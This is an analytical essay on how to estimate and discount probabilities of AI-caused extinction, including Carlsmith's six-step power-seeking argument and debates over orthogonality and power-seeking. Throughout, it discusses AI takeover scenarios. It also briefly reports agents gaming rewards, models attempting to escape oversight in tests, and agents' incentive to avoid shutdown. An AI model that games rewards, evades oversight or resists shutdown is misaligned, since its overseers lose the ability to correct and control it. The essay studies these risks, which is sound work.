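2. G loses little on those events. The average expected loss is about 0.0025 under the logarithmic score and 0.00003 under the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all events, F's lead is a hundred times smaller, at about 0.000025 and 0.0000003.
4. Luck makes a much bigger difference. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1, which is a standard deviation of about 0.3. Because luck averages out with the square root of the number of forecasts, detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many.

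If ε is the lowest probability that G will report, F's lead over G is proportional to ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. The number of forecasts needed to detect this lead therefore grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. When ε is 0.01, 1/ε⁴ is a hundred million and 1/ε⁶ is a trillion.

The reasoning is sound as a rough estimate, but it leaves out constant factors. Including them gives about two billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score. The numbers are this large mainly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. F and G would agree on about 99,000 of those. A test using only events with probabilities below 1% would need about 1,000 questions. About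 five of the events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten.

Larger errors would show up sooner. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one in a million chance, probably none will happen. If the forecasts were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that systematic overestimation of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong for fields with plenty of rare events. Smaller probabilities take more events to check, and forecasts of one in a million would take about 3 million.

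Research on scoring rules gives their argument limited support. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a proof that no proper scoring rule can always distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong about extreme values. The proof applies to forecasts of a quantity, such as rainfall, not to forecasts of yes-or-no events like extinction. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) makes the weaker claim that proper scoring rules may underweight extremes because they average performance over the whole distribution.

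The lack of comparable events is a more serious obstacle to checking forecasts of AI extinction than the scoring rules are. Three hundred forecasts about lightning, asteroids and plane crashes could reveal a forecaster's habit of overestimating small risks, but someone could judge all of these risks well and still misunderstand AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is right about AI extinction, though the trillion forecasts are not the main reason.

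Researchers can still study how people handle small probabilities by asking about risks whose probability is known. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then revised this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. The correct answer is around 1 in 50,000. In early results from a larger experiment, some ways of asking such questions produced more accurate forecasts than others.

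Estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Several hundred members of the public gave a median of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. When the researchers asked them again and supplied examples of unlikely events with their probabilities, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The second number is not obviously better, because when the researchers removed the smallest examples, several people chose the smallest one left, and they may have meant only "very unlikely". The researchers had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters, though an employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants.

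Forecasts of the steps toward a catastrophe could be checked more often than forecasts of the catastrophe itself. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate even how likely a particular AI capability is to help with one step of a cyberattack.

A reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that uncertainty applies to low forecasts as well as high ones. Neither a forecaster who says one in a million nor one who says 1% has a track record on AI extinction, and the lower number requires far more confidence in the argument behind it.

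### Are published forecasts too high or too low?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect forecasts of AI catastrophe are too high, partly because of how scoring rules treat mistakes. Overestimating a rare event barely worsens a forecaster's score, but someone who gives zero probability to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. They conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should rationally report the higher end.

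That doesn't follow from the scoring rule. Take a forecaster who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. This forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 0.34%, and would do worse by reporting 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that proper scoring rules reward reporting the mean, and suggest that the median, here 0.01%, may be closer to what people think of as their true belief. The mean is 34 times the median, but it is the right probability to act on because it gives the 1-in-100 possibility its proper weight. A forecaster who badly wants to avoid an infinite penalty might still report a higher number.

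Scoring rules probably had little effect on the 0.38%. Karger explains that the tournament's report relies mainly on what participants said they believed about the long-term risks, with no reward for accuracy.

Who chooses to make forecasts may matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that the forecasting community overlaps with groups already worried about extinction. Karger adds that three superforecasters declined to join the tournament because they didn't take the risks seriously, which would have left a more worried group. But some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away, to spend their time reducing the risks.

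Other pressures push forecasts down. Dickens repeats a comment that Metaculus users have joked about betting low on extinction, since nobody will receive a score if everyone is dead. Experience with short-term questions may also teach forecasters to expect too little change. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, someone who always says 0% has about an even chance of keeping a better record for 34 years than someone who correctly says 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat a simple rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

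Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and set them aside because they think advocates of restricting AI should bear the burden of proof. That is a view about policy, and it doesn't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. Nobody has measured how large these biases are, so they are a clearer reason to raise the chance that the forecast is wrong than to move the 0.38% up or down.

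### Why the floor does not make every disaster likely

The fallback probability in an argument-flaw floor has to suit the disaster being assessed. Using AI's fallback for every imaginable disaster could give each one a noticeable probability. For example, if the case against an alien invasion this century has a 10% chance of being wrong, a 5% fallback gives a floor of 0.5%, which is higher than the superforecasters' estimate for AI. AI differs from an alien invasion in three ways that affect the inputs.

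AI catastrophe has a more plausible mechanism than an alien invasion. Companies are deliberately building AI systems to be more capable and to act with less supervision, whereas nobody has found evidence that aliens exist or could reach Earth. The later steps from capable AI to catastrophe are more doubtful. The reader with the five-step estimate found many accounts of an AI takeover sketchy. Another reader replied that people can be sure of losing to the chess computer Deep Blue without knowing which moves it will make. This comparison shows why a forecast doesn't need a detailed story, but it applies only if AI would be far stronger than its human opponents, which is part of what the sceptics dispute.

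Expert disagreement also separates the two cases. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament did not materially change either side's views. The experts' median for AI extinction fell from 6% to 3%, but it remained about eight times the superforecasters'. No comparable group of specialists puts the chance of an alien invasion at several percent. When informed people disagree this much, at least some of them must be badly wrong, so we should assign a substantial probability to a low forecast being wrong. However, the disagreement may partly reflect a community's history. Thorstad, who doesn't think existential risk is very high, told Pierson and Gibert in *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* that concern for the far future came partly from transhumanism, a movement long interested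 in radical new technology.

The third difference is that conditions are changing for AI, which makes past safety less informative. Animals have lived on Earth for more than 500 million years, or 5 million centuries, without an alien invasion that anyone knows of. Laplace's rule turns that record into a chance of about 1 in 5 million per century. With a 10% chance of failure, the floor is 1 in 50 million. This record has the same survivorship problem as the record of inventions, but nothing suggests that an invasion has recently become more likely. But the decades of safe computing involved machines much less capable than people, so they are weak evidence about machines more capable than people. Even Freitas-Groff's lowest prior for AI, 1 in 10,000, gives a floor of 1 in 100,000 at the same chance of failure, which is 500 times the floor for aliens.

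New evidence could make the two cases more alike. The reader with the five-step estimate recalled an example, attributed to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which humanity receives reliable but vague news that aliens will arrive in 20 years. Forecasters would still lack a reference class and a good theory of how the aliens would behave, but the past 5 million centuries without aliens would no longer be reassuring.

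The same three features support a floor for AI catastrophe in general, but not a 5% fallback for a single detailed scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor mention one such scenario, in which AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

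## Discounting an estimate because its concepts may be confused

Arguments for AI catastrophe use concepts such as general intelligence, goals, power-seeking and superintelligence, and critics suspect that some of these terms have no definite meaning or change meaning partway through an argument. This would be a different fault from the one in Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, which was wrong even though everyone understood what it meant for the Earth to be 20 million years old. How much to discount an estimate for this depends on how likely the confusion is and how much danger the argument still supports when it is made without the disputed terms.

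### False claims and claims with no definite meaning

The AI Futures Project's forecast that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was false, but it was clear enough to settle a bet. The claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022 is less clear, because nobody could settle a bet on it without first deciding how to measure intelligence. People who agree on all the facts about computers might still disagree about the measure.

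It is hard to assign a probability to a claim whose concepts may be confused. Someone who gives a claim 30% has to give its denial 70%, which assumes that one of the two is true. If a term in the claim has no definite meaning, perhaps neither is true. A term with two definite meanings causes less trouble, because a forecaster can assign a probability to each reading. But an argument that switches between the meanings does not establish its conclusion. For example, rivers have banks and banks lend money, but it does not follow that rivers have places that lend money.

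A forecaster can avoid most of this difficulty by asking about the outcome instead. "AI kills everyone by 2100" has a clear meaning even if "superintelligence" does not. The forecaster can then estimate the probability that the argument's concepts are too confused to support its figure, and the probability of catastrophe if they are. This doesn't work if the outcome itself is unclear. According to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Anyone estimating the chance of disempowerment has to choose one of these meanings first.

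### Calculating the discount

Let *p* be the estimate if the concepts are sound, *q* the chance that they are too confused to support it, and *r* the probability of catastrophe that remains if they are. The discounted estimate is

(1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *r*.

This is the general correction formula applied to one kind of argument failure, with *r* as the fallback probability. If *p* is 20%, *q* is 50% and *r* is 2%, the result is

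0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%.

| Chance of confusion (*q*) | *r* = 0 | *r* = 2% | *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 18.2% | 19% |
| 50% | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| 90% | 2% | 3.8% | 11% |
| 95% | 1% | 2.9% | 10.5% |

If the concepts are as likely to be confused as sound, the 20% estimate falls by roughly half, which still leaves a large risk. Getting below 1% requires *q*, the probability of confusion, to be above 95% even if *r*, the risk given confusion, is zero, because a twentieth of 20% is 1%. If *r* is 2%, no value of *q* brings the estimate below 1%. Someone who accepts 20% if the concepts are sound, but lowers the estimate to 1 in 1,000 because they may be confused, must be at least 99.5% sure that they are, which is more confidence than most philosophical criticisms deserve.

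Only confusion that removes the support for the estimate counts toward *q*. Vague terms are often harmless. A doctor can estimate a patient's chance of going bald although no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. Concepts also need not be confused just because they are new, though new concepts make Tyler Cowen sceptical. A forecaster who has already allowed for confused concepts when judging whether the argument's theory is adequate should not discount the estimate for them again.

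A forecaster can look for harmful confusion by replacing each disputed term with a description of what it is supposed to mean and checking whether the number still seems right. In the three-step calculation that gave 0.4%, "outperforms human professionals" and "everyone dies" are fairly clear. The 5% chance that AI systems "permanently escape human control" is more doubtful, because control could mean being able to switch a system off, being able to correct it, or merely owning it, and a forecaster might give a different probability for each.

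### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. This is the *orthogonality thesis*, and Nick Bostrom's examples include a machine that cares only about making paperclips.

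Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if the first is about *general intelligence* and the second about *instrumental intelligence*. General intelligence is the human kind, which includes the ability to question whether a task is worth doing. Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching a given goal. They compare general intelligence to an army general, who has to keep deciding which objectives matter and may give up a battle to win the war, and instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order.

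Müller and Cannon think that if both premises use the same sense of "intelligence", one of them becomes doubtful. A system with general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might abandon the bad ones. A system with only instrumental intelligence might be like a chess program, which plays very well but can't reason about anything beyond the board and poses no threat. They imagine a superhuman Go program that works out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. They see no reason why a program that can reason that far beyond the game could not also conclude that some things matter more than Go.

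In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program could consider and reject the idea that killing people is bad, just as an intelligent person can consider and reject the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program values only games won, killing people isn't bad by its standards. It would also judge any proposed new goal by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer deciding whether to switch to protecting ecosystems would compare how many paperclips each goal would yield, and would usually keep its old one.

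Häggström accepts that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent system can have a fixed goal of this kind. The reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. Häggström is sceptical but gives the combination a probability above zero, and notes that it is unclear how to assign probabilities to claims about the nature of morality. The possibility lowers the risk without eliminating it. For example, if the three claims had a 10% chance of all being true, and their truth would remove all the danger, an estimate of 20% would fall to 18%.

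A superintelligent system might still be dangerous even if it acted on the true morality. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of a world in which the true morality is to maximize pleasure. In that world, the system would have a strong reason to replace people with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

Müller and Cannon have found a real ambiguity, but the case for danger doesn't depend on the full orthogonality thesis. It requires only that someone builds a very capable system with bad goals and that reflection doesn't correct those goals. People can reflect on their goals, and some still do great harm. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) also rejects the argument that intelligence and moral reasoning are so interdependent that a superintelligence must have good goals.

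The weaker premise implies that catastrophe is possible but not how likely it is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move from the claim that an intelligent system could have hostile goals to a stronger claim that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Anyone who repairs the argument with the weaker premise still has to estimate how often capable systems would have bad goals.

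### Intelligence as a single quantity that grows

Some arguments for catastrophe depend on how fast intelligence could grow. According to the *singularity hypothesis*, AI systems that improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

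In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept, and mainly disputes the claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy discoveries. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Physical limits can also slow growth, as can a single slow step that holds up the rest.

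These objections are that the growth claims are false, not that they are meaningless. The conceptual problem arises in saying what is growing. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad asks what kind of intelligence could have grown that much and also explain why a system a thousand times more intelligent than a person would have immense power.

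Measuring performance instead gives much slower growth. Thorstad reports that exponential increases in computing power led to only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. But this result also depends on the scale. Under the Elo system for rating chess players, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points about a hundred to one. Steady growth in a program's rating is therefore exponential growth in its odds against a fixed opponent. Since the same games can show linear or exponential growth depending on the scale, there is no single answer to how fast intelligence is growing, even for chess.

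A similar shift in meaning affects the philosopher David Chalmers's defence of the singularity hypothesis. Chalmers holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he says that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example is about design ability, not intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing such machines. If Chalmers instead spoke only of design ability, he would have to show that Turing's machines had any design ability themselves, and that Turing's advantage over an average person was small.

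Mistakes about growth are easier to spot when the quantity is well defined, as population is, because nobody has to argue about what is being measured. A model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued on the same path. The model was wrong. Population growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

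Giving up the idea that intelligence is a single quantity weakens the argument for an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't remove the evidence of rapid progress. Forecasters can ask how long a software task AI can complete, or whether it can solve a particular mathematical problem, without measuring general intelligence. On such questions, AI has mostly advanced faster than they expected. The number of systems also matters, because a million copies of a program that can do one engineer's job could do the work of a million engineers, however intelligence is defined.

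### Goals and power

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI systems will have goals, that the goals will be bad, and that the systems could overpower humanity. One gap is that "goal-directed" has several meanings. In its strictest sense, it describes a *utility maximizer*, a system that always takes the action with the highest expected score under a fixed scoring of outcomes. Many such systems would have a reason to seize every available resource, because almost any resource could help raise the score.

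No physical system can do all the calculations this requires, so real systems pursue goals less consistently. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to do so, let alone trying to control the world's resources. Companies want AI that achieves things for them, but this only gives them a reason to build systems that are goal-directed in a loose sense. If strict maximizers are hard to use safely, companies also have a reason to avoid building them.

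The meaning of "human-level" also shifts, because people's abilities change with their tools. Grace points out that an AI art system might work much faster than an artist in 2015 but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 who used AI tools.

Most of Grace's other gaps are about amounts, such as how far an AI system's goals can differ from human values before the result is disastrous, or how much more capable than a person a system must be to take over. On the second question, the Manhattan Project needed 100,000 people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. These questions have definite answers, even though nobody knows them yet. Doubts about them are reasons to lower *p*, and counting them toward *q* as well would count them twice.

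Grace also applies the argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from society's, seek power and can do things no individual can, yet few people expect them to destroy humanity. A defender could reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. But then the argument about AI should include the premise that AI lacks this restraint, because as usually stated it applies to corporations too.

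In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already addresses the gaps Grace identifies in the argument for AI risk, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. One of Grace's readers added that competition would favour more goal-directed systems, because an AI told to be the best investor it could be would earn more than one told to invest like a human. Another thought that the vagueness of the concepts was itself worrying, since people who cannot define what they value will struggle to explain it to an AI. Grace suspects that the vagueness of "control", "power" and "alignment" can be resolved without undermining the argument. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but sees no grounds for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

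"Power-seeking" has a similar problem. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of assigning value to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad explains that "power" in this theorem means being in a good position to achieve one's goals. An AI system that wanted only to save whales would seek power in that sense. The argument for catastrophe needs something much stronger, and Thorstad separates three claims:

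- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue it.
- Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Similarly, the first claim about AI could be true and the third false. Once the claims are separated, a forecaster can assign each a probability, and the confusion becomes ordinary uncertainty about *p*.

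Someone who still suspects a deeper confusion can add a *q* for it, but these criticisms do not justify a *q* near 95%. Each is compatible with a version of the argument that uses clearer terms, although that version may support a lower estimate.

### How much danger would remain

Predictions can be right even when the concept behind them is confused. In the 1840s, many English doctors and officials blamed cholera on *miasma*, or foul air from rotting matter. The term covered many kinds of smells and vapours and did not identify the cause, since cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water. Yet they were largely right that removing filth would reduce disease. The sewers London built after the stench of the Thames became unbearable in 1858 helped end the city's cholera epidemics. Other advice based on miasma was harmful. In the late 1840s, to get rid of smells, officials flushed sewage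 into the Thames, a source of drinking water, and probably made an epidemic worse.

The prediction about filth survived because it had independent support. Anyone could observe that dirty, crowded districts had more disease. Similarly, the value of *r* depends on what evidence of danger remains without the disputed concepts.

Some evidence comes from failures of existing systems, which can be described without a theory of general intelligence. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head because researchers rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. More advanced models have tried to escape oversight in tests.

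Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the danger in similarly plain terms, by asking what a system can do, how independently it acts, what it has access to and whether its safeguards fail. In their account, AI could cause a catastrophe without being conscious, hostile or better than people at everything. A catastrophe through human misuse requires even fewer assumptions, because a weapon built with AI's help would be just as deadly if the AI had no goals. Müller and Cannon also accept that badly designed or misused instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, and perhaps a catastrophe.

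The case for a low *r* is that none of this comes close to showing how everyone would die. Thorstad notes that many of the observed failures involved very simple systems, and argues that language models understand human intentions too well to repeat them on a catastrophic scale. When he gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. That is weak evidence about how a more independent system would behave, because a model's answers in conversation may not match its actions.

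Thorstad's stronger point is that without an intelligence explosion, governments and rival AI developers would have more time to respond to a dangerous system, and its abilities might be limited to things like hacking and persuasion. Even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that severe harm does not by itself imply extinction and that each step from one to the other needs its own argument. They give no probability and acknowledge that "capability" and "control" have no agreed measure, so their plainer description also contains vague terms.

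A forecaster can therefore reasonably use a higher *r* for a disaster that kills a million people than for extinction. The exact value of *r* matters most when the forecaster thinks confusion is very likely. If *p* is 20% and *q* is 50%, raising *r* from 0 to 5% raises the result only from 10% to 12.5%. If *q* is 90%, the same change raises it from 2% to 6.5%.

### The same discount for reassuring arguments

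Arguments that AI will be safe often use the same disputed concepts. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tested how AI models handle ethical decisions based on science fiction. It found that a model understood ethics and human intentions in the paperclip scenario, and presents this as evidence against the orthogonality thesis for AI approaching general intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the thesis does not apply to language models, because their training favours answers that are both factually correct and acceptable to people, so they learn knowledge and values together.

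Both arguments risk confusing two meanings of "having values". A system may give good answers to ethical questions without acting on them when it has a task to complete. And even if today's language models have good values, systems trained differently might not.

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% because general intelligence brings good values with it. If there is a 50% chance that this reasoning is confused, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it is, the estimate becomes

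0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.05%.

The discount that reduced 20% to 11% raises the sceptic's estimate more than tenfold. It narrows the gap between the two estimates from a factor of 200 to a factor of about ten. The sceptic could argue that 2% is too high, but would need reasons that do not assume general intelligence brings good values.

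## Handling uncertainty inside multi-step estimates

Clarifying a vague claim often splits it into several claims, each with its own probability, as when Thorstad separated three claims about power-seeking. A forecaster who wants a single figure then has to multiply the probabilities. The result depends on how uncertain each one is, whether their errors are correlated, and what the list of claims leaves out.

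### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known estimate of this kind, for the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which people permanently lose power to AI systems they can no longer control. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, and they make plans and understand what gaining power over people would do for them. The estimate is broken into steps, and the probability of each step assumes that all the earlier ones have happened.

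| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
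| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives four of his six steps a probability above 50%, yet their product is only about 5%. Small changes compound, so adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the result to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

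In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Even if he had become certain of the first step, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, so he had probably become more worried about some of the later steps too. Both of his estimates are now several years old.

When Carlsmith chose the probabilities behind his 5% estimate, he tried to allow for two general reasons to doubt the argument: detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. A reader who then applies the full correction for argument failure would count some of that doubt twice.

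### Replacing single numbers with a range of answers

Carlsmith gave each step a single probability and multiplied them, although he was unsure of each. In 2022 a health economist tried to carry that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The economist surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The economist assumed in the questions that someone invents advanced AI, and replaced Carlsmith's first step with one that excluded cases where people deliberately use AI to cause extinction. Pooling the answers to each step and multiplying the six results gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

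The economist then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

The results cluster at the low end because one low answer lowers the whole product and no high answer can make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, even if the sixth step is certain.

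The headline figure was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the original 18.7%. This was the *geometric mean of odds* of the 5,000 results. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. The ordinary average of the same results was 9.65%.

### Which average to bet on

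Suppose a bag holds 100 tickets. Either 1 or 49 of them win, and the two cases are equally likely. Someone draws one ticket. The chance that it wins is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 49% = 25%.

The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. A person who sold bets on the draw at that price would receive $9 for a bet worth $25 on average, losing an average of $16 each time. The arithmetic mean is the right probability for a single event because it follows from the same theorem as the correction formula.

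The same check works on the survey results. If 5% of the simulations give a risk of at least 50%, they alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so the total cannot be 1.6%. Anyone who thinks the simulations represent the possibilities fairly should bet as if the probability were 9.65%.

The simulation method came from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has seen signs of aliens. The average is misleading in that problem because it is a number of civilizations, while the question is whether there are any at all. If a coin toss decided whether the universe has ten billion other civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but finding none would not be surprising. For AI catastrophe, the simulations produce probabilities of a single event, so their arithmetic mean is the overall probability of that event.

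The geometric mean of odds is instead useful for pooling the opinions of forecasters who have judged the same question from similar evidence. If one says 1% and another 10%, it gives 3.2%, while the arithmetic mean gives 5.5%. It treats an event and its opposite alike, and it preserves the large difference in odds between 99% and 99.99%. If new evidence doubles every forecaster's odds, it doubles the pooled odds too, so the group gets the same result whether it pools before or after hearing the evidence.

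But the simulation can give great weight to a few people who are nearly certain. When the economist dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the 1.6% rose to about 7%. A simulated result also isn't any one person's opinion, because it combines one respondent's view of alignment with another's view of how governments would respond. It is better to multiply each respondent's own six answers before pooling the results, as the economist later did in reply to a reader.

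| Treatment of the 42 people's answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed at random across people | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The same survey can therefore support almost any figure from 1.6% to 18.7%, depending on the method. The economist defended the geometric mean only weakly and said that the spread of results mattered more than any average. The spread shows which step is most worth studying. In this survey, that step was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power. Non-experts gave people roughly even odds of containing it, while experts gave them about a one in four chance.

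### When the steps move together

Mixing people's answers at random across the steps nearly halved the arithmetic mean, from 17.3% to 9.65%. This mixing treats uncertainty about each step as independent of uncertainty about the others. Missing answers make the two figures slightly hard to compare, but most of the gap probably arises because some people gave consistently high answers and others gave consistently low ones.

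A toy case shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are six steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. If the steps are independent, each has an average probability of 0.6, and the average product is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. If a single hidden fact sets all six steps to 0.3 or all six to 0.9, the average is

0.5 × 0.3⁶ + 0.5 × 0.9⁶ = 26.6%.

| | Steps independent | Steps all move together |
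|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.7% | 26.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Chance that the product is below 3% | 66% | 50% |
| Chance that the product is above 50% | 1.6% | 50% |

The average probability, which is the one to bet on, is more than five times higher when the steps move together, even though no single step is judged more likely. The geometric mean hardly changes. A partial link between the steps also raises the average. If there is a one in five chance that a hidden fact sets all the steps and a four in five chance that they are independent, the average is about 9%, nearly double the 4.7% for independent steps.

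Several facts could link the steps in Carlsmith's argument. If AI goals are very hard to control, harmful power-seeking is more likely and harder to correct. Fierce competition would encourage companies to use risky systems and to keep using them after an accident.

The economist replied that the correlations in the survey were modest and mostly involved the alignment step, and that an error of a factor of two is tolerable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. This is a fair defence of the lopsided spread, which remains even if the answers are somewhat correlated, but a poor defence of the lower headline figure. When each person's answers are kept together, the arithmetic mean is 17.3%, close to the 18.7% that the simulations were meant to replace.

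The respondents' answers may be correlated across steps only because some people are pessimistic about everything. Even so, someone who doesn't know whether the pessimists or the optimists are right is still uncertain about a single fact that affects every step.

### Routes that a single chain leaves out

A chain of steps gives the probability of one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound for this reason, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for example, without the strong incentives that the second step requires. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate also excludes catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI, and smaller harms that gradually weaken institutions until a shock brings them down.

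One remedy is to add routes to the formula. *The Economics of p(doom)* has two. In both, someone builds AI capable of transforming the economy (probability *p*₁) and AI takes over (*p*₂). Catastrophe then follows if the AI is badly aligned (*p*₃), or if it is well aligned but doesn't accept correction (*p*₄). The total is

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

With the values that gave 0.38% earlier (20% for *p*₁ and 10% for the rest), the first route contributes 0.20% and the second 0.18%. Leaving out the second would cut the estimate almost in half. The factor (1 − *p*₃) keeps the formula from counting a badly aligned AI twice.

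*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how adding routes can inflate an estimate. People find moderate probabilities reasonable, so a long list of routes with a slightly inflated probability for each can make almost anything look likely. If 20 independent routes each have a 0.1% chance, the total is about 2%. A forecaster who is unwilling to assign less than 1% to any route gets about 18%.

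### Starting from survival

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what has to happen for humanity to survive AI, rather than the usual question of what has to happen for AI to destroy humanity. Their four answers are the safeguards that Grossi examined: technical barriers, a ban on research, alignment and oversight. The calculation is still a chain, but leaving out a safeguard makes the risk look too high.

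The reversal requires optimists to say which safeguard will work and how reliably, rather than just point out that each account of disaster is speculative. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that technical barriers or a ban will stop extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk of destruction at 5% or less, they also have to believe that alignment or oversight would work at least 75% of the time if such AI did arrive, because 20% × 25% = 5%.

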